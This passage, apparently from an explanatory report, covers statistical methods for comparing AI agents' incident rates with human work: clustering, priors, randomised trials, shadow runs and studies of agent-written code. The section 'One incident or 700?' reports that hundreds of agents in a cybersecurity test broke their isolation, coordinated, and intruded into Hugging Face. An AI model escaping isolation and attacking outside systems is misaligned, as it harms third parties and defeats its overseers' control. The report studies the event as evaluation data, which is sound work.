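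An evaluator with many customers can resample whole customers at random, recalculate the ratio each time and use the spread of the results as the interval. This method is unreliable when there are few customers or other clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on the normal distribution fail in small clustered samples, and that a Bayesian model of the clusters did better. Model versions are usually the hardest clusters to handle, because a company may have used only three or four. That is too few to estimate reliably how much versions differ, so the evaluator should report each version's incidents and exposure separately.

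### One incident or 700?

Agents can also act together, which makes it unclear what to count. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the intrusion. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that most of the activity came from a single internal model.

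METR gives no exact number of agents launched, so the table assumes 30,000.

*Incidents per 10,000 agents, assuming 30,000 agents*

| What the evaluator counts | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intrusion | 1 | 0.33 | 0.008 to 1.9 |
| Agents that took part, as if independent | 700 | 233 | 216 to 251 |
| Agents that took part, as one cluster | 700 | 233 | 6 to 1,300 |

The second row looks the most precise but is the least trustworthy, because the agents didn't make 700 separate decisions. They read one another's messages, and many had the same motive because the test had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. The third row keeps the 700 but gives it the uncertainty of a single event, assuming that another such event would involve as many agents. Its upper limit is more than 200 times its lower limit.

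The first row is the right one for estimating how often intrusions happen, though its denominator is questionable. If agents can find each other, 30,000 of them in one shared system are not 30,000 separate chances for an intrusion. The better unit of exposure is probably the test, or in a company the deployment, and OpenAI runs far fewer tests than agents. The count of 700 reflects how readily an agent joins in once others have begun. It also depends on the number of copies running, since launching twice as many might have produced 1,400 participants and still only one intrusion.

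A third way is to count actions, and the blog post *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of them. If the human baseline counts events, the agents' intrusion is one incident, just as a burglary by seven people is one burglary. The report can then give the number of participants as a measure of the incident's size.

### New versions and old records

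Gathering more exposure takes time, and the agent may change in the meantime, possibly without the company noticing. *Silent Updates* (2026) quotes Google's documentation for a model name that always points to the latest stable model. A log that records only that name can mix several versions, so the company should record the exact version with each task.

A new version of a model is not necessarily safer than the last. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested how often harmful prompts succeeded across eight model releases. Between generations, the success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% and 5% for two other families. The study tested deliberate attacks, not ordinary work.

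An evaluator who discards the old record at every update has almost no data left, while keeping all of it assumes that nothing changed. As a compromise, the evaluator can state a prior, which is what they believed before seeing the new data, and combine it with the new record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reworks Kalra and Paddock's figure this way. An assessor who is initially 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Those miles halve the remaining doubt, from 10% to 5%. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

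Zhao and colleagues then supposed that the manufacturer updates the car after those 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the original car needed because the calculation gives the new version no separate credit for meeting the safety goal. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the car stayed the same and only the conditions changed. In that example, 1,000 clean driving scenarios from winter counted as much as about 120 from summer.

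Statisticians disagree about how cautious a prior should be. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a few defensible beliefs and then use the most pessimistic prior that fits them, because a fully specified prior adds assumptions that nobody can justify. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues instead that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. Zhao and colleagues partly concede this, showing that a prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another. The pessimistic approach seems safer when the prior comes from the company that sells the agent.

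For the invented company, the simplest prior is the old record, given less weight. Suppose a new version of the agent has made 100 complex changes and had two incidents.

*Invented data: combining a new version's record with the old one*

| Weight on the old 25 in 500 | Combined record | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 100 | 2.0% | 0.2% to 7.2% |
| One fifth | 7 in 200 | 3.5% | 1.4% to 6.5% |
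| Full | 27 in 600 | 4.5% | 3.0% to 6.3% |

The first interval is exact, and the other two are Bayesian, using a gamma distribution for the rate. Depending on the weight, the estimate can be below the engineers' 3.0% or well above it. The evaluator should therefore fix the weight before the new results arrive and always include the first row.

### When one event outweighs the rest

Incident counts treat all incidents alike, but losses can differ by a factor of a thousand. Suppose 91 of the agent's 92 incidents cost the company $2,000 each, and the other destroyed customers' files and cost $2 million. The agent's average loss is then $109 per change, and 92% of it comes from that one event. Without that event, the average would be $9. If all 272 of the engineers' incidents cost $2,000 each, their average is $27 per change.

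Neither average is a reliable estimate of expected loss. When one event is observed, the exact interval for the expected number of events is 0.025 to 5.6, so the agent's expected loss could be between about $12 and $566 per change, even before allowing for case mix. The engineers had no severe events, but that record is compatible with a rate of up to three in 20,000 changes, which would raise their average to $327.

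Evaluators can get an answer much sooner by counting common mishaps instead of rare disasters. Kalra and Paddock list 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, compared with 1.09 deaths. By the rule of three, about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a machine crashes less often than people do, and about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries. But a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if the machine's crashes are as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes. An earlier comparison of Google's cars with human drivers, which Kalra and Paddock cite, suggested that the cars had fewer crashes that only damaged property, but it did not support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

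Agents may well differ from people in their mix of small and large failures, so the company should report serious harm as a count with an upper limit rather than averaging it into a cost per change. If that limit is too high to accept and more data would take years, the company can reduce the possible loss, for instance by keeping backups that the agent has no permission to delete.

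## Designs in which users do not choose

The bias from users' choices remains, however much data an evaluator collects, unless something other than users' judgement determines whether an agent or a human gets each task. An evaluator can assign tasks at random, or look for cases where an outage, a fixed rule or a rollout schedule determined the assignment.

| Design | What it needs | What it estimates | Main risk |
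|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing | Tasks that either side could safely take | Effect of starting with the agent, on those tasks | Users withhold or abandon tasks |
| Encouragement | A prompt or access rule that changes how much users delegate | Effect on tasks whose assignment the prompt changes | The prompt changes few assignments, or affects the work in other ways |
| Outages and rate limits | Interruptions unrelated to the tasks | Effect on tasks the agent would have got | Users wait for the agent to return |
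| Risk-score cut-off | A rule that people follow, and many tasks near the cut-off | Effect on tasks near the cut-off | Users adjust the scores |
| Staggered rollout | Many teams with different starting dates | Effect of access on a team's total incidents | The teams' rates were already moving apart |
| Shadow run | A realistic, isolated copy | Quality of the agent's work on the same tasks | Some faults appear only in live use |

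### Random routing

Random routing comes closest to the target trial in the invented company's protocol. An engineer writes a request, grades its difficulty as usual and marks whether the agent and a person could both safely take it. If so, software randomly assigns it to one of them with equal probability. The evaluator later compares incident rates by that first assignment, even if someone else finished the work.

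Apart from chance differences, the coin flip balances every characteristic of the tasks, including unrecorded ones such as how vague a request was. But the engineer has to mark a task as suitable or unsuitable before the flip. Otherwise, an engineer who saw that the agent had been assigned a fragile change could declare it unsuitable, and the agent's arm would lose its hardest tasks.

The result applies only to tasks that engineers marked as suitable for both the agent and humans. If they exclude most complex changes, the trial provides no evidence about giving those changes to the agent.

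Rare incidents make such trials very large. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each arm needs roughly

$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}
$$

tasks. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell 1.0% from 0.8%, the company needs 7.84 × 0.0178 ÷ 0.000004, or about 35,000 tasks in each arm. Those are the invented company's rates for moderate changes.

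*Tasks needed for 80% power at the invented company*

| Outcome | Agent's rate | Engineers' rate | Tasks in each arm | Changes of this kind on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, routine changes | 0.20% | 0.30% | 39,100 | 20,000 |
| Incident, moderate changes | 1.0% | 0.8% | 35,000 | 13,500 |
| Incident, complex changes | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1,500 | 6,500 |
| Repair within 30 days, moderate changes | 10% | 8% | 3,200 | 13,500 |

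A trial of moderate changes would need more than five times as many moderate changes as the company has on record. The trial of complex changes is feasible, but it would do the most damage. All these numbers are based on independent tasks, so they would have to be higher if incidents cluster.

The last row shows why trials often use a more common outcome. If changes need repairs ten times as often as they cause incidents, and the relative difference between the agent and engineers is the same for both outcomes, the trial needs about a tenth as many tasks. But repairs, like minor crashes, may not predict serious outcomes equally well for the agent and engineers. An agent that makes many small mistakes but tests its code thoroughly could need more repairs and still cause fewer outages.

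### A trial of 106,000 women

Swedish researchers measured both a more common outcome and a rarer one in a trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each of the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others, so the trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work rather than AI with people.

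The main outcome was interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed it and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. The researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to have an 80% chance of showing that AI support led to at most 20% more of these cancers.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published results on a more common outcome, cancers found at screening, much earlier. Their paper *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* analysed the first 80,000 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ, meaning that they had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never cause harm.

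Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. These rates imply only about 82 cancers in the first group and 93 in the second. The ratio was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below 1.20, so the trial met its standard for showing that AI support was not unacceptably worse. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction as a finding.

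Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that, despite the trial's size, none of MASAI's three analyses covered the most serious outcome, death from breast cancer. They also did not cover overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

Selection was hardly a problem in MASAI. Software assigned each woman's images to a group after the examination, and only 0.2% of the women in the early analysis had opted out. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

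### Randomising a prompt or access

Users may not accept a coin flip. An encouragement design leaves the decision with them but randomises something that influences it, such as a message suggesting the agent. The effect of using the agent is then

$$
\frac{\text{incident rate with the prompt} - \text{incident rate without it}}{\text{agent's share with the prompt} - \text{agent's share without it}}
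$$

Suppose users give the agent 40% of moderate changes without a prompt and 60% with one, and the overall incident rates are 0.88% and 0.92%. The estimated effect of assigning a change to the agent is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 0.2 percentage points. It applies only to the borderline changes, a fifth of the total, whose assignment the prompt altered. The calculation assumes that no user does the opposite of what the prompt suggests and that the prompt affects incidents only by changing who does the work. A message such as "this looks simple" could violate the second assumption by making reviewers less careful.

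Encouragement designs need even more tasks than random routing. The prompt alters only one assignment in five, so the difference between the arms shrinks to a fifth and the required sample grows 25-fold, to about 875,000 changes in each arm.

Randomising access to the agent usually changes more assignments than a prompt does. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised an agent that handled standardised enquiries, and the other 345 worked without it. Fewer than 10% of chats were eligible for the agent, and workers did not choose which ones.

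On eligible chats, the agent shortened conversations and had little effect on how often customers came back within seven days about the same problem, but customers' ratings fell substantially. Both quality measures are common, and a company that used only repeat contacts would have missed the drop in ratings. Human supervisors preserved quality when they took over chats with technical problems the agent couldn't solve, but they were less successful when the system handed over a chat because the customer was already frustrated.

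Workers with the agent also gave more attention to the chats it could not take. An evaluator who used those chats as the human baseline would have compared the agent with people whose work had improved because of it. Randomising workers avoids this problem by providing a group that the agent does not affect. However, it gives less precise estimates than randomising chats would, because Wang and colleagues had 680,676 chats but only 647 workers.

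### How selection returns inside a trial

Random assignment prevents users' choices from biasing a comparison only if users submit their tasks regardless of how those tasks might be assigned, and then finish them. METR's trials with experienced open-source developers show that these conditions have become hard to meet.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look more productive by splitting a job into more pieces. They were free to ignore the AI even when they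 were allowed to use it, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust users' own impressions of an agent, including their impressions of its safety.

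METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR concluded that these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI and others refused to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

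Selection continued after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

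Unfinished tasks would also distort incident rates. Suppose each arm of a trial gets 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, and the agent and people have the same incident rates, 0.5% on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones. If the agent finishes every task and people abandon half of their hard ones, the agent would cause 14 incidents and people only 9.

*Invented data: an equally safe agent and people, when people abandon hard tasks*

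| Denominator | Agent | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks | 14 in 1,000 (1.4%) | 9 in 900 (1.0%) | 1.40 |
| Assigned tasks | 14 in 1,000 (1.4%) | 9 in 1,000 (0.9%) | 1.56 |

Counting each task under the arm it was assigned to makes the bias slightly worse here, because an abandoned task stays in the denominator but cannot cause an incident. If possible, the evaluator should have someone finish every task, and otherwise report the share of tasks left unfinished in each arm alongside the incident rates.

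METR considered several new designs, including shorter trials with better pay. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer people might agree to join if they could end up with no AI. METR also considered giving everybody the same task, and has since tried this. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's pilot, in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

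When researchers set the task, participants can't withhold it from the AI, but a single task is a poor sample of anyone's work. The pilot also compared two AI models with each other, so it provides no human baseline.

The 19% slowdown no longer describes current AI. In a July 2026 article listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents plausibly more than double the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic. He based this estimate on an economic model and the amount of code merged, not on a trial. As AI gets more useful, it becomes harder to find people who will work without it, so the best time to collect a human baseline is before most people depend on agents.

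### Outages, limits and cut-offs

Outages sometimes determine who does a task. If the agent is unavailable for an afternoon, engineers have to do work they would otherwise have delegated. The evaluator can compare all requests that arrive during outages with those that arrive at similar times when the agent is working. As in an encouragement design, dividing the difference in incident rates by the difference in the share of requests the agent handles gives the agent's effect on the incident rate.

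Outages allow a fair comparison only if they are unrelated to the risk of the requests. A cloud failure that stops the agent may also break the company's own service, and the resulting incidents would count against the engineers. Users may also hold difficult requests until the agent returns, so the evaluator should classify each request by when it arrived. Per-user rate limits are less reliable than outages because people reach them by delegating a lot.

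Outages also provide little data. If the invented company's agent had been down 1% of the time, engineers would have taken over about 200 of its changes, and about one of those would have caused an incident.

A fixed rule can be more informative. Suppose the company sends every change with a risk score below 30 to the agent and the rest to engineers. Changes scoring 29 and 30 are almost equally risky, so a jump in the incident rate at the cut-off suggests a difference between the agent and the engineers. The evaluator fits a line to the incident rates on each side and measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The result does not apply to changes far from the cut-off, such as those scoring 5 or 90. It is also biased if engineers adjust scores to move changes across the cut-off, or if the company requires extra review for changes above it.

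Ben-Michael and colleagues cite studies of decision algorithms that used such cut-offs, and others that used the near-random assignment of cases to decision-makers with different habits. The second approach would not fairly test an agent, even if requests reached engineers at random and some engineers delegated far more than others. An engineer who delegates a lot may also write better or worse code, or review the agent's work differently, and either would affect incidents directly.

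### Staggered rollouts

A company that plans to give every team an agent can have the teams start at different times, preferably in random order. Until the last team starts, the teams still waiting show how incident rates would have changed without agents.

Suppose one team gets the agent in March, and its incidents rise from 9 to 10 per 1,000 jobs. Over the same period, the rate for a team still waiting for the agent falls from 9 to 8 because the company has improved its tests. Comparing the first team with its own past suggests the agent added 1 incident per 1,000 jobs. Subtracting the waiting team's change gives an estimate of (10 − 9) − (8 − 9) = 2. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that without the agent the two teams' rates would have changed by the same amount.

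The result covers all of a team's work, including tasks that engineers keep, so it doesn't matter how users divide tasks between themselves and the agent. Managers can use it to see how giving a team access to the agent affects total incidents, but not whether the agent is safer than a person on any particular task.

Rollouts rarely involve enough teams for precise estimates. Sánchez mentions a staggered randomised trial in stroke care with only four centres. If teams volunteer to go first, they may already have been improving faster than the others. The agent may also change during the rollout, so that early and late teams use different versions.

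### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the agent attempts a task on a copy of the system while a person does the real work. The evaluator sees two attempts at the same task, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. The agent can also attempt work that would be too dangerous on the real system, such as making permanent changes. Shadow runs help a company decide whether the agent should take over engineers' tasks.

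METR ran a test of this kind after the fact, using 18 tasks from two projects in its 2025 trial. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from that period, started from the same code as the human developers. On average, its code passed the developers' own tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that the project could not have accepted any of them without changes. Even attempts that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work. METR knew which code was the agent's, so the comparison was not fully blind.

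Passing tests is still an imperfect guide to whether maintainers would accept a newer agent's code. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified.

Shadow runs measure incidents poorly because a copy has no customers or real traffic. An evaluator can count faults that tests or reviewers find, but must look for them as hard in the person's version as in the agent's. The evaluator should also check that the agent cannot reach anything beyond the copy. In several of METR's runs, the agent found the human solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs.

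### Risky tasks and stopping rules

A randomised trial gives some tasks to whichever side does them worse. Medical researchers usually justify this by their uncertainty about which treatment is better. The invented company has little doubt that engineers handle complex changes better, because the agent's recorded incident rate on them is 5% and the engineers' is 3%. Splitting 3,000 of these changes evenly would cause about 30 more incidents than leaving them all to engineers, and customers would be harmed.

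The company could reduce the harm by giving the agent a smaller share of the changes. If engineers get four changes for every one the agent gets, the trial needs about 1,075 changes for the agent and 4,300 for engineers to keep the same power. The expected number of extra incidents falls from 30 to about 22, but the trial needs almost 80% more changes in total. Limiting the trial to reversible changes would probably protect customers more, but the results would apply only to such changes.

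Refusing to run a trial also has drawbacks, because engineers at the company already give the agent complex changes without any plan to learn from the results. MASAI's researchers told women about the trial in their screening invitations and let them opt out. A company could similarly inform its customers and leave out the systems of those who object.

The evaluator should set stopping rules before the trial starts. Lång and colleagues could have halted the MASAI trial if AI-supported screening had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the 5 they expected from ordinary screening. But they made the formal check only after 80,000 women had joined, because they needed that many to rule out such a drop reliably. Until then, they monitored how often radiologists called women back for further tests, since a fall in that rate could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

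For moderate changes, the company could stop the trial if the agent causes 60 incidents within its first 5,000 changes. An agent whose true rate equaled the engineers' 0.8% would reach that limit in about one in 500 trials, and an agent with twice that rate would reach it in 99% of trials. The company can check the count every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the count never falls.

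An evaluator who tests for a difference at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, and stops at the first positive result, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time brings the overall risk back to 5%. After the first case of serious harm, such as the permanent loss of customers' files, the company should pause the trial and find out what happened, without waiting for any statistical threshold.

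## A real case: is code written by agents more faulty?

Most public evidence about faults in agents' code comes from open-source projects, where users chose the agents' tasks and researchers analysed the records afterwards. The published results conflict. Knowles (2025), in *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work*, reports that the company CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in pull requests co-written by AI as in human ones. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests needed more repairs than people's, and Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, also found more bug fixing in agents' code. But Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that developers later changed agents' code less often than people's.

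| Study | Outcome | Sample | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Issues in the submitted code | 320 AI-coauthored and 150 human pull requests | 1.7 times as many |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A verified fix within 30 days | 2,012 agent and 4,063 human pull requests | 1.62 times the odds (1.10 to 2.39) |
| Xia and Miller | Later corrections to each line | Agents' and people's commits in 182 repositories | 46% higher rate |
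| Rahman and colleagues | Any later change to each line | 2,794 pull requests in 215 repositories | 17% lower rate (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.75 to 0.93) |

CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits if readers believe that AI's code needs more checking. The other three studies come from universities. Two of them, one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues and one by Rahman and colleagues, used AIDev, a public data set of pull requests that five coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub, plus a smaller set opened by people. They reached different answers from overlapping data, so the results must depend heavily on the choice of outcome and method.

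### Issues, fixes and edits

CodeRabbit's count is the furthest from an incident rate because it includes issues such as inconsistent names and poor formatting. Readability issues were more than three times as common in the AI-coauthored pull requests, while logic and correctness issues, which are more likely to cause failures, were 75% more common. Knowles reports that CodeRabbit normalised its counts but does not mention any matching by task or project. The intervals came from a Poisson model, which makes them too narrow if one misunderstanding produces several issues in the same pull request.

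Counting repairs comes closer to measuring incidents. In the period for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had data on both groups, 3.68% of agents' accepted pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. That is about one extra fix for every 75 accepted pull requests. The relative difference hardly changed when agents and people were compared within the same repositories, so it can't be explained by agents working in more fault-prone projects. Errors by the AI model that verified the fixes probably don't explain it either, because when one of the researchers checked fixes the model had identified, 90% were genuine for both agents and people.

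Later edits are weaker evidence of faults than bug fixes are, because developers also edit code to extend it. Code can also stay unchanged because it works well or because nobody uses it. In Rahman and colleagues' data, developers had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's by the end of 2025, with each pull request weighted equally. Agents' code could therefore need fewer edits overall and still need more bug fixes. Xia and Miller found that the overall rate of later changes was about the same for both groups, but agents' code had more corrections.

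The studies' different outcome measures don't fully explain the conflict between their results. Rahman and colleagues also classified the commits that changed the code. Corrections made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's. Multiplying these shares by the shares of lines changed suggests that corrections changed about 10% of the agents' lines and 11% of the people's. This estimate is rough because it applies shares of commits to lines, but it doesn't show the 46% excess that Xia and Miller found.

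Differences between the agents may explain some of the disagreement. The low rate of change in the study by Rahman and colleagues comes from GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The rate for Devin, which Cognition sells as an autonomous engineer, did not differ from the rate for people. Code from Cursor and Claude Code seemed to change sooner than people's, but the study had only 44 pull requests from Cursor and 31 from Claude Code, too few to be sure.

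The result also depends on the method of comparison. If pull requests aren't weighted equally, a few huge ones dominate, and the hazard ratio becomes 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20. The dates of the code also matter, because the typical pull request by Copilot, Codex, Cursor or Claude Code entered its project in June 2025, and the typical human one in April. For these four agents together, the hazard ratio was 0.76, but it rose to 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24) when Rahman and colleagues compared only code accepted in the same repository and month. Few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month, so this estimate is imprecise, but the agents' apparent advantage could be due to the difference in dates.

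### What adjusting for size removes

Rahman and colleagues adjusted for the number of lines and files in each pull request. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not, so their odds ratio includes any extra faults that agents cause by writing more code than the job needs. But if agents got larger jobs, not adjusting for size makes them look worse than they are. An evaluator who has only the finished code can't tell whether a pull request is large because the agent wrote more than it needed to or because the job was larger.

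Counting lines can also favour authors who write longer code, before any adjustment. Suppose an engineer does a job in 100 lines and an agent does it in 150, and maintainers later have to change 30 lines of each. That is 30% of the engineer's code and 20% of the agent's, so the agent's code appears to last longer even though both caused the same amount of work.

This could affect real comparisons. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Both typically changed three files, but the agents' tended to change somewhat more lines. Counting fixes per requested job would avoid the problem, but public repositories seldom record jobs that way.

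### Tracing a bug to the commit that caused it

Many studies of faulty code work backwards from the repair. The usual method is SZZ, named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes the original version as follows.

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or replaced.
3. Look up which earlier commit last changed each of those lines, using the version-control system's "blame" records.
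4. Mark those earlier commits as possible sources of the bug.

An evaluator can then calculate the share of agents' commits and the share of people's commits that SZZ marks. But the method misses many bugs. If a change left out a safety check, the fix may only add lines, which leaves nothing to trace. *AgentSZZ* (2026) cites figures from the Linux kernel, where 17.5% of bug fixes were of this kind. In another 7.2%, the fault came from a file that the fix didn't change. If agents leave out checks more often than people do, SZZ will miss a larger share of the agents' bugs.

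SZZ can also attribute a bug to the wrong commit. If an agent tidies up a faulty line without changing what it does, the agent becomes the line's last author and the bug is attributed to it. Some versions of SZZ try to filter out such changes.

Another bias favours agents that mostly fix bugs, because some analyses don't allow a commit that fixes one bug to count as the source of another. Those commits still add to an author's total commits, but never to the author's count of bugs. In the sample of Rahman and colleagues, fixes made up 41.3% of the pull requests by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 35.0% of those by people. If every kind of change had the same chance of introducing a bug, whoever wrote it, excluding fixes as sources would make the agents appear about 10% less likely to introduce bugs, because only 58.7% of their changes could count as sources, compared with 65.0%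 of people's. The evaluator can avoid this by letting fixes count as sources, or by removing them from the denominator as well.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for later fixes to the same file. This method can find a missing check, though it still misses repairs made entirely in another file.

All these methods depend on recognising a fix, and agents may label their fixes more clearly than people do. Rahman and colleagues classified commits by the words in their messages, and couldn't classify 15.9% of the commits that changed people's code, compared with 10.6% of those that changed agents' code. If the extra 5.3 percentage points were all bug fixes, the share of bug fixes would be higher for people's code than for agents'.

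The way a search matches keywords can even create a large difference where there is almost none. Rahman and colleagues tried a search that also matched keywords inside longer words. It classed 29.7% of the commits that changed agents' code as testing or security work, compared with 18.8% for people's code. Most of these matches were false, because the keyword "auth" appears in the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. Matching only whole words reduced the shares to 3.9% and 3.5%.

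### Ranking agents by acceptance

Other studies of AIDev measure how often projects accept agents' pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 of them. Projects accepted 77.9% of Codex's, 74.5% of Cursor's, 71.9% of Claude Code's, 68.0% of Copilot's and 61.6% of Devin's. But acceptance varied by task, from 84.0% for routine chores to 55.4% for performance improvements, and the agents did different mixes of tasks. Bug fixes were 41.6% of Copilot's work, while new features were 52.5% of Claude Code's.

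| Task | Acceptance, all agents | Agent with the highest acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 82.1% | Claude Code, 92.3% |
| Restructuring code | 71.2% | Codex, 74.3% |
| New features | 66.1% | Claude Code, 72.6% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% | Codex, 83.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% | Cursor, 77.8% |

Claude Code was third overall but first for new features and documentation. Devin was last overall, but projects accepted 64.7% of its pull requests for tests, compared with 59.6% of Codex's. The top results for documentation and tests each come from fewer than 20 pull requests. Of 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on the same kind of task, only six were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

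Task mix explains only part of the gaps in acceptance rate between agents. New features made up 28.9% to 52.5% of an agent's work, a spread of about 24 points. Projects accepted documentation about 16 points more often than new features, so replacing that much feature work with documentation would raise an agent's acceptance rate by about 4 points (0.24 × 16), much less than the 16-point gap between Codex and Devin. Most of that gap probably comes from bug fixes, where projects accepted 83.0% of Codex's pull requests and 45.6% of Devin's.

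The dates covered also affected the ranking. Devin's record began in December 2024, months before Codex's and Copilot's. When Pinna and colleagues used only the 11 weeks with data for all five agents, Devin's acceptance rate rose to 68.0%, level with Copilot's.

Even within one kind of task and one period, the ranking may reflect differences between projects as much as differences between agents. In Russo's sample, 285 of 392 repositories had pull requests from only one of the five agents. If a strict project uses only Devin, it lowers Devin's acceptance rate, and the project has no pull requests from other agents that would help reveal its strictness. Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited for a decision, even after adjusting for the agent and the kind of change.

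Acceptance doesn't measure faults, either. Codex had the highest acceptance rate, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reverted (undid) its changes about half as often as people's. They reverted Devin's about 1.3 times as often as people's, and the other three agents did not clearly differ from people. But in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 5.5% of Codex's accepted pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 3.7% of Devin's and 3.5% of Copilot's, the other two agents with large samples. A buyer could rank Codex first or last of these three, depending on which outcome they compared. Codex's accepted work may need more fixes because projects review it less before accepting it, which leaves more for developers to fix afterwards.

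### Unequal review

Reviewers look at agents' code less often in some settings. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined 2,232 accepted pull requests from June and July 2025, all by outside contributors without permission to change the project's code directly. Other people had reviewed 82.7% of the human pull requests and 63.6% of the agents'. After adjustment for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests.

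That figure is easy to misread because it refers to odds. People had about 4.8 reviewed pull requests for every unreviewed one, and agents had about 1.7. The share reviewed was only 23% lower for agents.

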